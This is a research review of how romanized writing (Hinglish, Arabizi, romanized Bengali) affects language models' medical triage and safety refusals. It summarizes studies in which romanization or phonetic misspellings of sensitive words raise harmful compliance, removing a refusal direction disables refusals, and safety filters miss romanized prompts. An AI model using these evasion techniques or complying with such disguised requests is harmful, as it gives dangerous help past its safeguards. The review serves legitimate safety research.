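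### Sorting medical messages by urgency

For *Script Gap*, researchers worked with an Indian nonprofit that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn babies on WhatsApp. They sampled 3,153 messages in English, Nepali and five Indian languages, more than half of them in Latin letters. Eight models labelled each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell, and the researchers compared these labels with human ones.

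The researchers also built a set of paired prompts from HealthBench, a public collection of health conversations. They took 453 prompts whose urgency physicians had already judged and used GPT-4o to translate each one into all six languages in both scripts. Five leading models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanized versions. The score is weighted F1, which combines how many cases of each kind a model catches with how often its labels are right.

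On the real messages, the four best models mostly became more hesitant when the text was romanized. They labelled 12.8% of the non-emergencies in native script as too vague to tell, compared with 25.2% of the romanized ones. But they dismissed 21.2% of the emergencies in native script as non-emergencies, compared with only 15.3% of the romanized ones.

### Errors with and without understanding

To test whether the models had misread the messages, the researchers used Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave GPT-5.1 each message with Qwen's English reasoning and asked it to judge whether Qwen had understood the main medical facts, regardless of whether the final label was right. The table shows what share of Qwen's errors on romanized text occurred even though it had adequately understood the message.

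| Language | HealthBench errors | Made despite understanding | Errors on real messages | Made despite understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 122 | 91.8% | 234 | 72.6% |
| Punjabi | 128 | 82.0% | 73 | 46.6% |
| Marathi | 167 | 66.5% | 62 | 38.7% |
| Nepali | 156 | 61.5% | 32 | 34.4% |
| Telugu | 191 | 30.9% | 153 | 26.1% |
| Kannada | 177 | 30.5% | 103 | 19.4% |

Qwen understood most of the Hindi prompts it got wrong, but 69.1% of its Telugu errors came from failing to understand the prompt. Misreading accounted for a larger share of errors on real messages in every language, perhaps because people's spelling is harder to read than GPT-4o's.

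The Hindi figure is weaker evidence against the comprehension explanation than it seems, because it covers all of Qwen's errors on romanized Hindi, including those it would have made in any script. Qwen got 122 of the 453 Hindi prompts wrong, or 27%. Its score in English was only 74.7, even on a selection that left out the hardest prompts, so most of the Hindi errors probably have nothing to do with spelling. Qwen made 69 more errors in Telugu than in Hindi. Misreading can account for all of that difference, since Qwen misread about 132 of the prompts it got wrong in Telugu and about 10 of those it got wrong in Hindi.

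### Prompts understood in both scripts

A second analysis deals with this problem by keeping only the HealthBench pairs that Qwen understood in both scripts, and it again excludes the hardest prompts.

| Language | Pairs | Native script | Romanized | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 364 | 76.5 | 74.5 | −2.0 |
| Punjabi | 324 | 72.3 | 73.1 | +0.8 |
| Telugu | 174 | 73.7 | 72.7 | −1.0 |
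| Nepali | 257 | 75.7 | 71.0 | −4.7 |
| Marathi | 263 | 72.6 | 63.7 | −8.9 |
| Kannada | 145 | 79.1 | 67.9 | −11.2 |
| All | 1,527 | 74.8 | 70.9 | −3.8 |

Once Qwen had understood the prompt, it did as well in native script as in English, but slightly worse in Latin letters. One test message described stomach pain and a fever three days after colon surgery. Qwen correctly labelled it an emergency when it was written in Devanagari. When it was in romanized Hindi, Qwen listed the surgery, pain and fever as red flags in its reasoning, but then chose the middle label, citing the lack of detail about severity.

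Some of the remaining gap could come from misreading, though the researchers attribute all of it to script. GPT-5.1 accepted reasoning with small distortions or missing details as long as the overall medical picture was right, and a small detail can change how urgent a case is. When people checked 20 of its verdicts in each language, they agreed with 95% in Hindi but only 75% in Nepali, so some pairs that counted as understood probably weren't.

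Leftover misreading would be most likely in the languages that Qwen reads worst. That fits Kannada but not Telugu, which Qwen misread about as often but where the gap was only 1 point. Chance may explain part of this pattern, since the researchers give no margins of error and the gap in Kannada is roughly 16 prompts. They also found that Qwen's labels changed more often on romanized text when they varied the randomness of its answers.

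For Hindi, the remaining gap is 2 points, or about seven of 364 prompts, which is too small to show that anything other than misreading lowers the score.

### Converting messages back to native script

The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite the real romanized messages in native script or translate them into English. GPT-4o and Qwen3-80B then labelled these versions.

| Model | Native messages | Romanized messages | Romanized, converted to native script | Romanized, translated into English |
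|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5 | 75.9 | 80.1 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3-80B | 78.2 | 70.5 | 78.0 | 77.1 |

Converting the romanized messages to native script recovered all of what GPT-4o had lost and nearly all of what Qwen3-80B had lost. The romanized messages therefore contained the information the models needed, unlike the sentences that Jawad and colleagues converted into Bengali script with fixed rules.

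Qwen3-80B's improvement could simply mean that GPT-4o reads romanized text better than Qwen3-80B does. GPT-4o's own improvement is more informative, because the same model both interpreted the messages and judged their urgency. It could work out what they meant when that was its task, but it didn't make full use of that ability when it judged their urgency directly. This is hard to classify as either understanding or misunderstanding, because a model may be able to read a message but read it less carefully when given a different task.

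A better overall score did not always mean safer answers. When GPT-4o had to convert every message and reason about it step by step, the share of emergencies it caught in romanized messages fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. When it did this only for messages it had first labelled too vague, it caught 69.3%.

### What triage can show about refusals

Medical triage resembles refusal in that the model has to notice something serious in a message and act on it. But the researchers put the triage rules in the prompt, including a list of emergency symptoms. When a model has to refuse a request, it normally has no such list and relies on what it learned in safety training.

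For that reason, the gap in triage shows at most that a model can act less reliably on romanized text even when refusal training plays no obvious part. It can't show that safety training misses romanized text, and a similar gap in refusals might have the same general cause.

Calling a message too vague is a mistake in triage, but a model that responded to a harmful request by asking for more detail would give no harmful help. Much of the loss in *Script Gap* comes from models calling messages too vague, so the size of that loss can't predict how much harmful help would increase.

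### Harmful requests in mixed Hindi and English

Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, tested harmful requests directly and checked whether the answers stayed on topic. They rewrote 460 requests from three public test sets as questions about imagined situations. Each request exists in English and in Hinglish (here, romanized Hindi with many English words). They also wrote a third version that misspells sensitive words but keeps their sound. The misspellings raised the rate of harmful answers further in two of the four models.

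The next table leaves out the misspelled version. GPT-4o mini judged the answers, and its judgments agreed well with those of human graders. The on-topic share excludes refusals.

| Model | Harmful answers: English | Hinglish | On topic: English | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 24% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 34% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% | 65% | 98% | 89% |
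| Mistral 7B | 68% | 74% | 99% | 94% |

GPT-4o mini's harmful answers more than doubled, while 99% of the answers it gave stayed on topic. Llama 3's harmful answers rose more than fivefold, with almost no loss of relevance. If these two models had misread many of the requests, more of their answers should have been off topic. Misreading therefore probably doesn't explain most of the increase, though it may have mattered more for Gemma.

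These results are better evidence for the coverage explanation than the triage scores are, but they don't isolate romanization. Aswal and Jaiswal had no Devanagari version, so their comparison changes the language, mixes in English and romanizes the spelling at once. The sensitive words also mostly stayed in English, unlike in plain romanized Hindi. All four models date from 2024.

Nawal and colleagues found a similar pattern between languages in four commercial models that understood nearly all the Hindi and Chinese requests. To rule out differences in which requests got through, they compared only requests for which a model had opened the web page in both English and the other language. Harmful answers were still 19 to 39 percentage points more common in each of the six other languages than in English. The Hindi requests were in Devanagari, so Latin letters can't explain the loss of safety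 in Hindi.

### Do split words explain the failures?

Aswal and Jaiswal argue that a model learns during safety training to react to the usual tokens for dangerous words, and that an unusual spelling replaces these with fragments that also occur in harmless words. In their view, the model can still work out the meaning from the rest of the sentence, but the fragments do not trigger a refusal.

Ordinary romanized Hindi could have the same effect. One of their published prompts includes the usual Hindi word for "discrimination" in Latin letters, and Llama 3 splits it into five tokens.

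To test the idea, the researchers estimated how much each token in a prompt pushed Llama 3 towards a refusal. Sensitive words in English and ordinary Hinglish had a strong influence, but the word fragments in the misspelled version had little.

This result was likely, though, because Aswal and Jaiswal picked requests that seldom got harmful answers in ordinary Hinglish but often got them when misspelled. In their published example, the misspelled version also has Hindi words where the ordinary one has English, so spelling isn't the only difference.

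Applying the account to ordinary romanized text raises a larger problem. Llama 3's harmful answers rose from 6% in English to 34% in Hinglish, even though the sensitive words generally kept their English spelling and therefore their usual tokens. Something other than the splitting of those words must have caused the rise. Banerjee and colleagues found that sensitive words lose influence in ordinary mixed text, but the sensitive word in their Hindi example was itself in Hindi. The two findings are compatible if a word loses influence when its own form changes, through translation or spelling.

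### A change halfway through the model

Aswal and Jaiswal next looked for where in Llama 3 the failure occurs. The model processes text in 32 successive layers. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to tell harmful English prompts from harmless ones using only the model's internal activity. They then applied these classifiers to misspelled Hinglish prompts.

The English classifiers reached about 99% accuracy on the Hinglish prompts in layers 7 to 17, but only about 50%, no better than guessing, from layer 24 onwards. Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that the model recognizes the harm in its middle layers and loses track of it later. However, the later layers might still contain this information but represent it differently in Hinglish, which could also cause a classifier trained on English to fail.

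They then retrained the layers after layer 17. One method trained the model to have similar internal activity for the English and misspelled versions of a prompt. Another trained it to give the same output for both, using the original model's output for the English version as the target. They tested the retrained models on 521 new prompts.

| Retraining | Harmful answers | On topic |
|---|---|---|
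| None | 46% | 94% |
| Similar internal activity | 40% | 42% |
| Same output | 19% | 86% |
| Both | 22% | 91% |

Making the model's internal activity similar restored the classifiers' accuracy but barely reduced the harmful answers, and it made the other answers irrelevant. So the signal the classifiers detect is not enough to produce a refusal. Training on matched outputs cut harmful answers by more than half.

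Aswal and Jaiswal present the retraining as causal evidence for a gap between pretraining and safety training. It shows that the later layers can learn to refuse these prompts. But they call the splitting of words the root cause, and the retrained model refused more often even though it still split words into the same fragments.

Token splitting is therefore better understood as part of the coverage explanation than as a third explanation. It could explain how a refusal learned from standard spellings fails to carry over to unusual ones. If splitting were a separate cause, badly split words should still escape refusal after safety training includes them, and the retraining suggests they don't. Splitting can also make text harder for the model to understand, so it may contribute to comprehension failures too.

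Aswal and Jaiswal report no refusal rate for harmless prompts after the retraining, so some of the improvement could come from the model becoming more cautious about Hinglish in general.

### The same refusal mechanism in different languages

Other researchers have looked inside models for the mechanism that produces refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) compares a model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and calls the difference the refusal direction. Removing this direction from chat models' activity made them stop refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

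Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested refusal directions in 14 languages, including Arabic. Removing the refusal direction found in English also disabled refusals in the other languages, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. Models therefore seem to use much the same mechanism to refuse in many languages, so a model that fails to refuse in one of them may have the mechanism but not activate it.

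Wang and colleagues think refusal fails because models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, which would be closer to the comprehension explanation. Their figures fit this only partly. On a measure of separation where higher is better, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. But it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German, even though its separation was clearer in Yoruba.

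The refusal mechanism may not be universal across languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports a refusal direction close to the English one in Belarusian, but not in Bashkir, Tajik or Yoruba.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that models often detect the harm in a request but still fail to refuse it. They tested three small open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with a lot of web text, 78.9% in a middle group that includes Hindi and Arabic, and 43.9% in languages with little web text.

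The researchers measured a harm signal, using a direction learned only from the first group of languages. Even where refusals were rare, the signal was usually stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had a stronger signal than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But the signal was weaker overall in languages with little web text, so fewer harmful requests reached the level at which the models refuse. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, many refusals returned.

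This result favours the coverage explanation, but a harm signal doesn't prove that a model has understood a request, since a few recognizable words might be enough to produce it. Aziz and colleagues also found that the models still answered some requests after the signal was strengthened, so the weak signal doesn't explain every failure.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, examined Sarvam-30B, an Indian model that reasons before answering. They used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle of the model, the harm signal in the Indian languages was considerably weaker than in English but pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of about 0.9 (1 would be identical).

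Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its many internal components, called experts. The experts most closely linked to harm overlapped substantially between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but hardly at all in the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this late divergence is why a model can detect harm in every language but refuse more consistently in some than in others.

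They also strengthened the harm signal at every step as the model wrote its answer. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. It could evidently refuse in these languages when the signal was strong enough. The experiment compared languages, not scripts, so it did not test whether the signal is even weaker in romanized Hindi or Bengali.

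### Romanized words inside models

Two studies examined the effect of script. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model links a romanized word to the same concept as the word in native script. They had a model translate a word such as "elephant", copied its internal activity for that word, and inserted it while the model was translating a different word, such as "sun". If the copied activity carries the concept, the model should produce "elephant" in the second translation.

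In Hindi and four other Indian languages, the results were almost identical whether the copied word came from native script or Latin letters. These models were trained mainly on English, and both spellings seem to lead to the same concept in them, which should help refusals carry over to Latin letters. But Saji and colleagues used simple, common words with regular machine romanization, and recognizing one such word is much easier than understanding a whole message with irregular spelling.

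Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, reach the opposite conclusion. They tested three small open models on 385 harmful requests in 18 languages, including Hindi and Arabic, and compared translations with romanized versions. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 15% of the Hindi requests in Devanagari and 99% of the romanized ones. They argue that romanization destroys the model's internal signal of harm before it can trigger a refusal, whereas in native-script translations the signal often remains but is too weak to trigger one.

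That would support the comprehension explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. The main measurements of the harm signal in *Minionese* come from ordinary translations, so they show little about how romanization affects that signal. The 99% would also include any fluent answers to misread questions, since Ifebi and colleagues excluded only garbled answers.

Some of their other results suggest a problem with the conversion or the scoring. Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so romanizing it should change little beyond its accents. Yet Qwen2.5 7B refused only 25% of the requests in ordinary Yoruba and all of the romanized ones. Until someone explains that difference, the Hindi figure is weak evidence about the size of the gap as well as its cause.

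## Which remedies close the gap, and what that says about its cause

Developers can cheaply produce refusal examples in standard Arabic by machine-translating English ones. If refusals learned from these examples carried over to Arabic written in Latin letters, developers would not need to collect romanized examples. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) tested this in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, using five models that already refused most harmful requests in standard Arabic. ALLaM 7B and Fanar 9B are built mainly for Arabic, while Llama 3 8B and the two sizes of Qwen2.5 are multilingual.

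### Training on refusals in standard Arabic

The training data paired harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers. When trained without the helpful answers, ALLaM, Fanar and Llama refused at least 96% of harmless prompts after only ten training steps.

The selected version of each model, trained mostly on helpful answers, refused between 90.0% and 92.8% of the harmful prompts in AraSafe, a collection of 12,077 prompts written by people, mostly in standard Arabic. These versions also refused 14% to 23% of AraSafe's harmless prompts. Llama and both Qwen models refused harmless prompts more than twice as often as before the training, while ALLaM and Fanar refused them less often.

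For Arabizi, Zbib and colleagues used a different set of 730 prompts, 210 of them harmful and 520 harmless. They used GPT-4o mini to write the Arabizi versions and a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, to label which answers were refusals. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused.

| Model | Harmful: standard Arabic, before | Arabizi, before | Arabizi, after | Harmless: standard Arabic, before | Arabizi, before | Arabizi, after |
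|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 94.8 | 70.0 | 74.8 | 10.8 | 45.0 | 43.3 |
| Fanar 9B | 93.3 | 43.8 | 53.3 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.3 | 83.8 | 88.6 | 16.0 | 49.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.2 | 22.9 | 34.8 | 6.0 | 14.6 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 30.0 | 43.3 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 11.2 |

Training in standard Arabic raised the refusal rate for harmful Arabizi requests by 5 to 13 percentage points in all five models. None reached 90%, and Fanar and both Qwen models stayed below 55%. With only 210 harmful prompts, the margins of error before and after training overlap for every model except Qwen2.5 7B, though it is unlikely that all five rose by chance.

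The Arabizi results aren't directly comparable with the 90% to 93% on AraSafe because the prompts differ. The same 210 requests in standard Arabic are a fairer comparison, and the models refused 86% to 95% of those even before the training. Zbib and colleagues do not have full results for the trained models in each written form, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between standard Arabic and Arabizi the training closed.

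### Harmless messages in Arabizi

Llama refused the largest number of harmful Arabizi requests, but it also refused about half of the harmless ones. After training, it refused 57.1% of the harmless requests (297 of 520). Only 270 of the harmless requests were about sensitive subjects, so Llama refused at least 27 that had nothing sensitive in them.

Subtracting a model's refusal rate on harmless prompts from its rate on harmful ones gives a rough idea of how well it tells them apart. For Llama, the difference was 78 points in standard Arabic but only 34 in Arabizi, and training reduced the Arabizi figure to about 32. Llama refused more Arabizi prompts overall without getting better at picking out the harmful ones. The other four models improved by 6 to 11 points each, but their differences after training ranged from 15 points for Qwen2.5 3B to 51 for Fanar, compared with 80 or more in standard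 Arabic.

Both the coverage and comprehension explanations predict that refusals learned in standard Arabic will carry over only partly to Arabizi, the latter because practice at refusing requests in standard Arabic does not teach a model to read Arabizi. The refusals of harmless prompts slightly favour the comprehension explanation, at least for Llama and ALLaM, which seem to have understood many messages only roughly. Both models may also have reacted to the unusual spelling itself, as Claude 3 Sonnet seems to have done when it cited copyright.

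Fanar did the opposite and refused fewer prompts of both kinds in Arabizi than in standard Arabic. Zbib and colleagues don't break down the Arabizi answers further, so it isn't clear whether Fanar gave harmful help or misread the requests. They had people check 300 answers across all the written forms, including 44 in which a model failed to refuse a harmful request properly. Of these, 25 gave harmful help, nine mixed a refusal with some help, six were confused and four steered the user towards something safe. Only ten of the 44 were answers to Arabizi prompts, too few to show what usually happens when a model fails to refuse one.

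The Arabizi prompts weren't always natural, either. Two annotators looked at 30 of them and judged 22 natural or mostly natural, six understandable but unnatural, and two invalid or changed in meaning.

Qwen3Guard is a larger concern because it matched the human verdict on only 77.5% of the Arabizi answers, compared with 87.5% to 95% for the other written forms. Even the two annotators agreed on only 75% of the Arabizi answers. Errors this common could hide part of a real improvement, or create a false one if the trained models learned to word their refusals in a way that Qwen3Guard recognized more easily.

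All five models are also small, which is another reason for caution. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (2025) reports near-perfect results for a much larger ALLaM model on tasks that mix Arabic with English or Arabizi. Repeating the training on a model that reads Arabizi that well would test coverage better, because misreading would account for less of the gap.

Al Ghanim and colleagues predicted that the most effective remedy would be training in standard Arabic that included requests altered to get past a model's safeguards. Zbib and colleagues used ordinary requests, so they did not test that exact proposal, but their results make it look less promising. They hypothesize that the lack of Arabizi in their training data is part of the problem, but they did not test this by training a model on Arabizi refusals.

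### A classifier trained on romanized Bengali

*BanglaShield* uses romanized text to train a filter rather than a chat model. The filter, also called BanglaShield, labels each prompt as safe, offensive, harmful or severe. The paper trains one version on each of the three written forms and another on all three, then tests every version on every form. Scores are out of 100 and weight the four labels equally.

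| Tested on | Trained on Bengali script | Trained on code-mixed | Trained on romanized | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

The version trained on Bengali script scored 39.4 on romanized prompts, about half the score of the version trained on romanized text. This seems to support the coverage explanation. MuRIL, the Indian-language model underlying the classifier, included pairs of native-script and transliterated text in its pretraining, but that wasn't enough for the classifier to apply what it had learned in Bengali script to romanized text.

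The version trained only on romanized prompts also failed in the other direction, scoring 44.7 on Bengali script. MuRIL presumably reads that script at least as well as Latin letters, so poor reading is unlikely to explain the result.

But a small classifier is weak evidence about how a large chat model learns to refuse. BanglaShield has 237 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), less than a hundredth as many as Gemma 4 31B. A model that size may rely mostly on particular tokens, and the two scripts have almost none in common. Saji and colleagues found that some larger models link a common Hindi word to the same concept in either script. This gives a refusal learned in one script more chance of carrying over to the other.

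The classifier could also have learned shortcuts. Most of the safe prompts came from product reviews that the researchers had put into fixed templates, so it could score well on them by recognizing the template alone. It would then fail in another script, where the template looks different, even if it had not learned to detect danger in either script. The same program romanized the training and test prompts, so the classifier was not tested on the variety of spellings that people use.

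Even without these problems, the experiment couldn't separate the two explanations, because training on 7,172 labelled romanized prompts teaches a model both to identify dangerous prompts and to read romanized Bengali. The score of 84.4 also doesn't prove that the forms help each other, since the version trained on all three had three times as many examples. And a classifier only has to choose a label, which may not predict how a model responds to a request. Command A+ labelled most unsafe romanized prompts as safe, yet seldom gave harmful help when it answered them.

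### Filters that already exist

The same researchers tested three existing filters that screen a prompt before the chat model answers. They also tested a filter that blocked any prompt the chat model itself had labeled harmful or severe. The table averages the results over the six chat models.

| Filter | Unsafe prompts labelled safe: Bengali script | Romanized | Harmful compliance: Bengali script | Romanized |
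|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 35.8% | 34.0% |
| Chat model's own label | 47.0% | 63.4% | 30.2% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 51.8% | 27.5% | 19.3% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 60.4% | 19.6% | 22.5% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 62.9% | 16.5% | 22.6% |

PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed about twice as many unsafe prompts when the text was in Latin letters. The coverage explanation fits IndicGuard well, because it covers Bengali but not romanized Bengali. It fits PolyGuard less well, because PolyGuard wasn't designed for Bengali in either script. If training data were all that mattered, PolyGuard should have done about equally badly on both. It probably did better on Bengali script because its underlying model reads that script better, which is consistent with the comprehension explanation.

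Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer romanized prompts than native-script ones, but it missed more than half of both. All the filters reduced harmful compliance in both scripts, and PolyGuard and IndicGuard reduced it considerably more than the chat models' own labels did. They also blocked up to 63% of the offensive prompts, which usually called for a useful answer. Adding one of them would therefore prevent some harmful help but also cause many unnecessary refusals.

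### Converting the message before answering

Al Ghanim and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no training. In a system prompt, they told GPT-4 to identify the language of each message, convert the text to its usual script, translate it into English, and only then answer. They also told it to work out what the writer meant using its knowledge of the language's sounds and of which words usually occur together. They tested this prompt and a shorter version without that last instruction on the 520 harmful requests in transliterated Arabic.

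| Outcome | No instructions | Full instructions | Shorter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 13.3% | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| Refusal with advice | 22.5% | 33.5% | 26.2% |
| Mere translation | 23.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Misunderstanding | 28.7% | 15.6% | 18.3% |
| Harmful help | 12.1% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

With the full instructions, GPT-4's harmful answers fell from 63 to 4, and its refusals of both kinds rose from about 36% to 83%. The advice on sounds and context made little difference, so most of the benefit came from converting and translating.

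Misunderstandings fell from 149 to 81, which is consistent with the comprehension explanation. If that explanation is right, GPT-4 refused more often because the instructions made it work out what each message meant. In *Script Gap*, converting medical messages to native script also recovered most of the performance the models had lost.

One argument for the coverage explanation is that GPT-4 must already have understood much of the 63 requests it originally helped with. Conversion turned them into standard Arabic and then English, the forms in which it had learned to refuse. After conversion, GPT-4 gave harmful help 0.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for requests sent in standard Arabic and 0.4% for those sent in English. Translating the requests into English may therefore have mattered more than restoring the Arabic script.

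The gap could still come from poor comprehension, because a careful translation may have restored dangerous words that GPT-4 had missed. The published totals don't show what happened to each of the 63 requests, so they can't settle the question.

The instructions might also have made GPT-4 more cautious about everything. Al Ghanim and colleagues report no results for harmless prompts with these instructions, so the instructions may also have caused refusals that users would find annoying. Their results are for transliteration with accented letters, which GPT-4 understood better than Arabizi. It had misunderstood 61% of requests in Arabizi with digits, so it can't be relied on to convert them.

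The researchers themselves had doubts about conversion. GPT-4 often converted or translated messages without being told to and still gave some harmful answers. A developer could instead use a separate program, such as the one Gharami and colleagues trained to turn romanized Hindi and Bengali into native script. But the chat model would then receive only the converted text, so a mistake in one important word could make a harmful request look harmless, or the reverse.

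### The missing experiment

The most direct test of the coverage explanation would be to add romanized refusals to a chat model's safety training and compare the result with an otherwise identical model. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Nile-Chat's developers kept Latin-script text in the training stage that covered safety, but this alone doesn't show what the romanized examples contributed. Aswal and Jaiswal retrained Llama 3 on misspelled Hinglish and more than halved its harmful answers, but the misspellings were deliberate and the text contained a lot of English.

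Research on other languages suggests that such training would help. According to *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), safety behaviour learned in well-resourced languages carries over more reliably to another language when the training also includes text in that language. But this result is about whole languages, and a model usually has more to learn about a new language than about a second spelling of one it knows.

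*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes a method for producing the training data. The researchers replaced the dangerous words in English requests with blanks, translated the remaining text, and filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms. The resulting pairs are closely matched, so a model can't learn to refuse a request from its phrasing alone. They used 2,500 English requests to produce training and test prompts in 44 languages, and report that training on this data made models more resistant to attacks and reduced refusals of harmless prompts.

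None of their variants changes the script, but someone could romanize the sentences before filling in the blanks. The harmless versions would need checking. Native or fluent speakers who reviewed a sample agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They often disagreed with a harmless label because the softened request still seemed harmful to them.

Neuwinger and colleagues also found that some recent models have little gap to close, at least in the standard form of each language. Across 60 languages, Qwen3.5 27B gave harmful answers to an average of 0.4% of translated requests, about the same as in English, and refused only 3.5% of the harmless ones. Olmo 3.1 32B's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% in English to 13.7% in translation. An experiment on romanized refusals would be more informative with a model like Qwen, because if it refused fewer harmful requests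 in Latin letters, a general weakness outside English would be unlikely to explain the drop.

The experiment would also need a control for practice in reading romanized text. A researcher could train three copies of the same model: one on extra refusals in native script, one on the same refusals in Latin letters, and one on only ordinary questions and answers in Latin letters. All three would need the same amount of training, with enough helpful answers to prevent the blanket refusals that Zbib and colleagues saw. If the copy trained on ordinary romanized text improved as much as the one trained on romanized refusals, the original model probably had trouble understanding romanized text. If only the romanized refusals helped, its safety training probably didn't cover romanized requests well enough.

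Both causes may matter. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tested models on instructions in romanized Indian languages mixed with English. Most models scored below 50% at detecting toxic text in this form, which the paper attributes to safety data that is mostly in English. But Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo also lost an average of 5 to 8 points across all the tasks when the instructions were mixed, so poorer comprehension may have contributed.

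If Ifebi and colleagues are right that romanization weakens the signal of harm before it reaches the refusal mechanism, training on more refusals in native script should achieve little, because the model would first have to learn to recognize harm in Latin letters. Either kind of romanized training might teach it that, so an improvement in both copies would not by itself show whether the model had learned to read the words or to treat them as warnings. Testing each copy on harmless romanized questions would help tell these apart, because better reading should improve those answers too.

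Refusal rates alone could be misleading. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that refusal rates in Hausa were close to their maximum for every version of a model, including one with no extra training. That version looked safe because it could not write fluent Hausa.

Counting only harmful answers would also treat confused answers as safe. In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, the model Tiny Aya seemed 96% safe on harmful code-mixed prompts, but it refused only 66% of them and gave confused answers to about another 30%. Training that helped such a model read mixed text could turn the confused answers into refusals, harmful help or some of each.

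## How many people write this way, and whether the tests resemble their writing

Romanization is a bigger safety problem if people ordinarily write to chatbots in Latin letters than if only people looking for weaknesses do. In the best available sample, most people writing in Hindi used Latin letters. But the sample comes from a health service, and the share was much lower for some other languages.

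### WhatsApp messages to a health service

The *Script Gap* sample consists of WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health nonprofit. Excluding 321 messages in English, it breaks down as follows:

| Language | Romanized messages | All messages | Share romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 702 | 860 | 82% |
| Telugu | 383 | 523 | 73% |
| Punjabi | 227 | 356 | 64% |
| Kannada | 210 | 463 | 45% |
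| Nepali | 87 | 212 | 41% |
| Marathi | 165 | 418 | 39% |

The researchers give the Hindi share as 83%, although their counts work out to just under 82%. For Telugu, the reported and calculated shares are both 73%. The 83% may describe the full collection of about 133,000 conversations from which they drew the sample, or it may be a mistake.

The sampling method matters more than this small difference. The researchers used a stratified sample, dividing the conversations into groups and taking some from each to cover every language and a range of message lengths. The sample therefore doesn't show how common each language is among the service's users, and the overall romanized share, 56%, depends on how many messages the researchers took in each language.

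The shares within each language are more informative, but they could also be inaccurate if romanized messages tend to be longer or shorter than others. Kannada and Marathi each have exactly 253 native-script messages, which could be a coincidence or a sign that the researchers limited the number of messages in each script. If they did, the shares would partly reflect those limits.

Subject to that caution, people who wrote in Kannada, Marathi and Nepali used native script more often than Latin letters. Hindi, Marathi and Nepali all use Devanagari, but the romanized share is about twice as high for Hindi as for Marathi or Nepali. The difficulty of typing Devanagari is therefore unlikely to be the only reason so many people romanize Hindi.

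The researchers also apply the 56% to the 41 million people the nonprofit has reached and estimate that about 23 million users could face more triage errors. But the 41 million includes all caregivers and patients in its programs since 2014, whether or not they sent WhatsApp messages.

### Urdu, Bengali and Arabic

The best figure for Roman Urdu comes from an older study, *Analysing Emergent Users' Text Messages Data and Exploring its Benefits* (Bilal, Rextin and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed 116 students at a Pakistani university and collected words from their text messages. About 73% of the students generally typed in Roman Urdu, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and a random sample of their words was consistent with this. They chose it mainly because it was easy and they expected the recipient to understand it. Students at one university may not write like other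 Pakistanis, and their habits may have changed since.

A much larger and more recent count is available for Bengali. Islam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Female YouTube Content Creators in Bangladesh*, collected 558,827 comments on videos that twelve channels published between January 2021 and August 2026. They classified 24.2% of the comments as Banglish (here, romanized Bengali freely mixed with English), 32.0% as Bengali script and 33.5% as English. Most of the rest contained only emoji. Of the comments that were neither English nor only emoji, about 43% were in Latin letters.

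The share of comments in Banglish varied a good deal by subject. On the beauty and fashion channels, 51.9% of all comments were in Banglish, while on the cooking channels 50.6% were in Bengali script. A single percentage for all Bengali writers would not show these differences.

The classification was also rough. A program counted a comment in Latin letters as Banglish if it contained any of about a hundred common Bengali words, such as *apu*, an affectionate word for an older sister. An English comment that only addressed the presenter as *apu* would count as Banglish, while a Bengali comment with none of the listed spellings would count as English. Nobody knows which error is more common.

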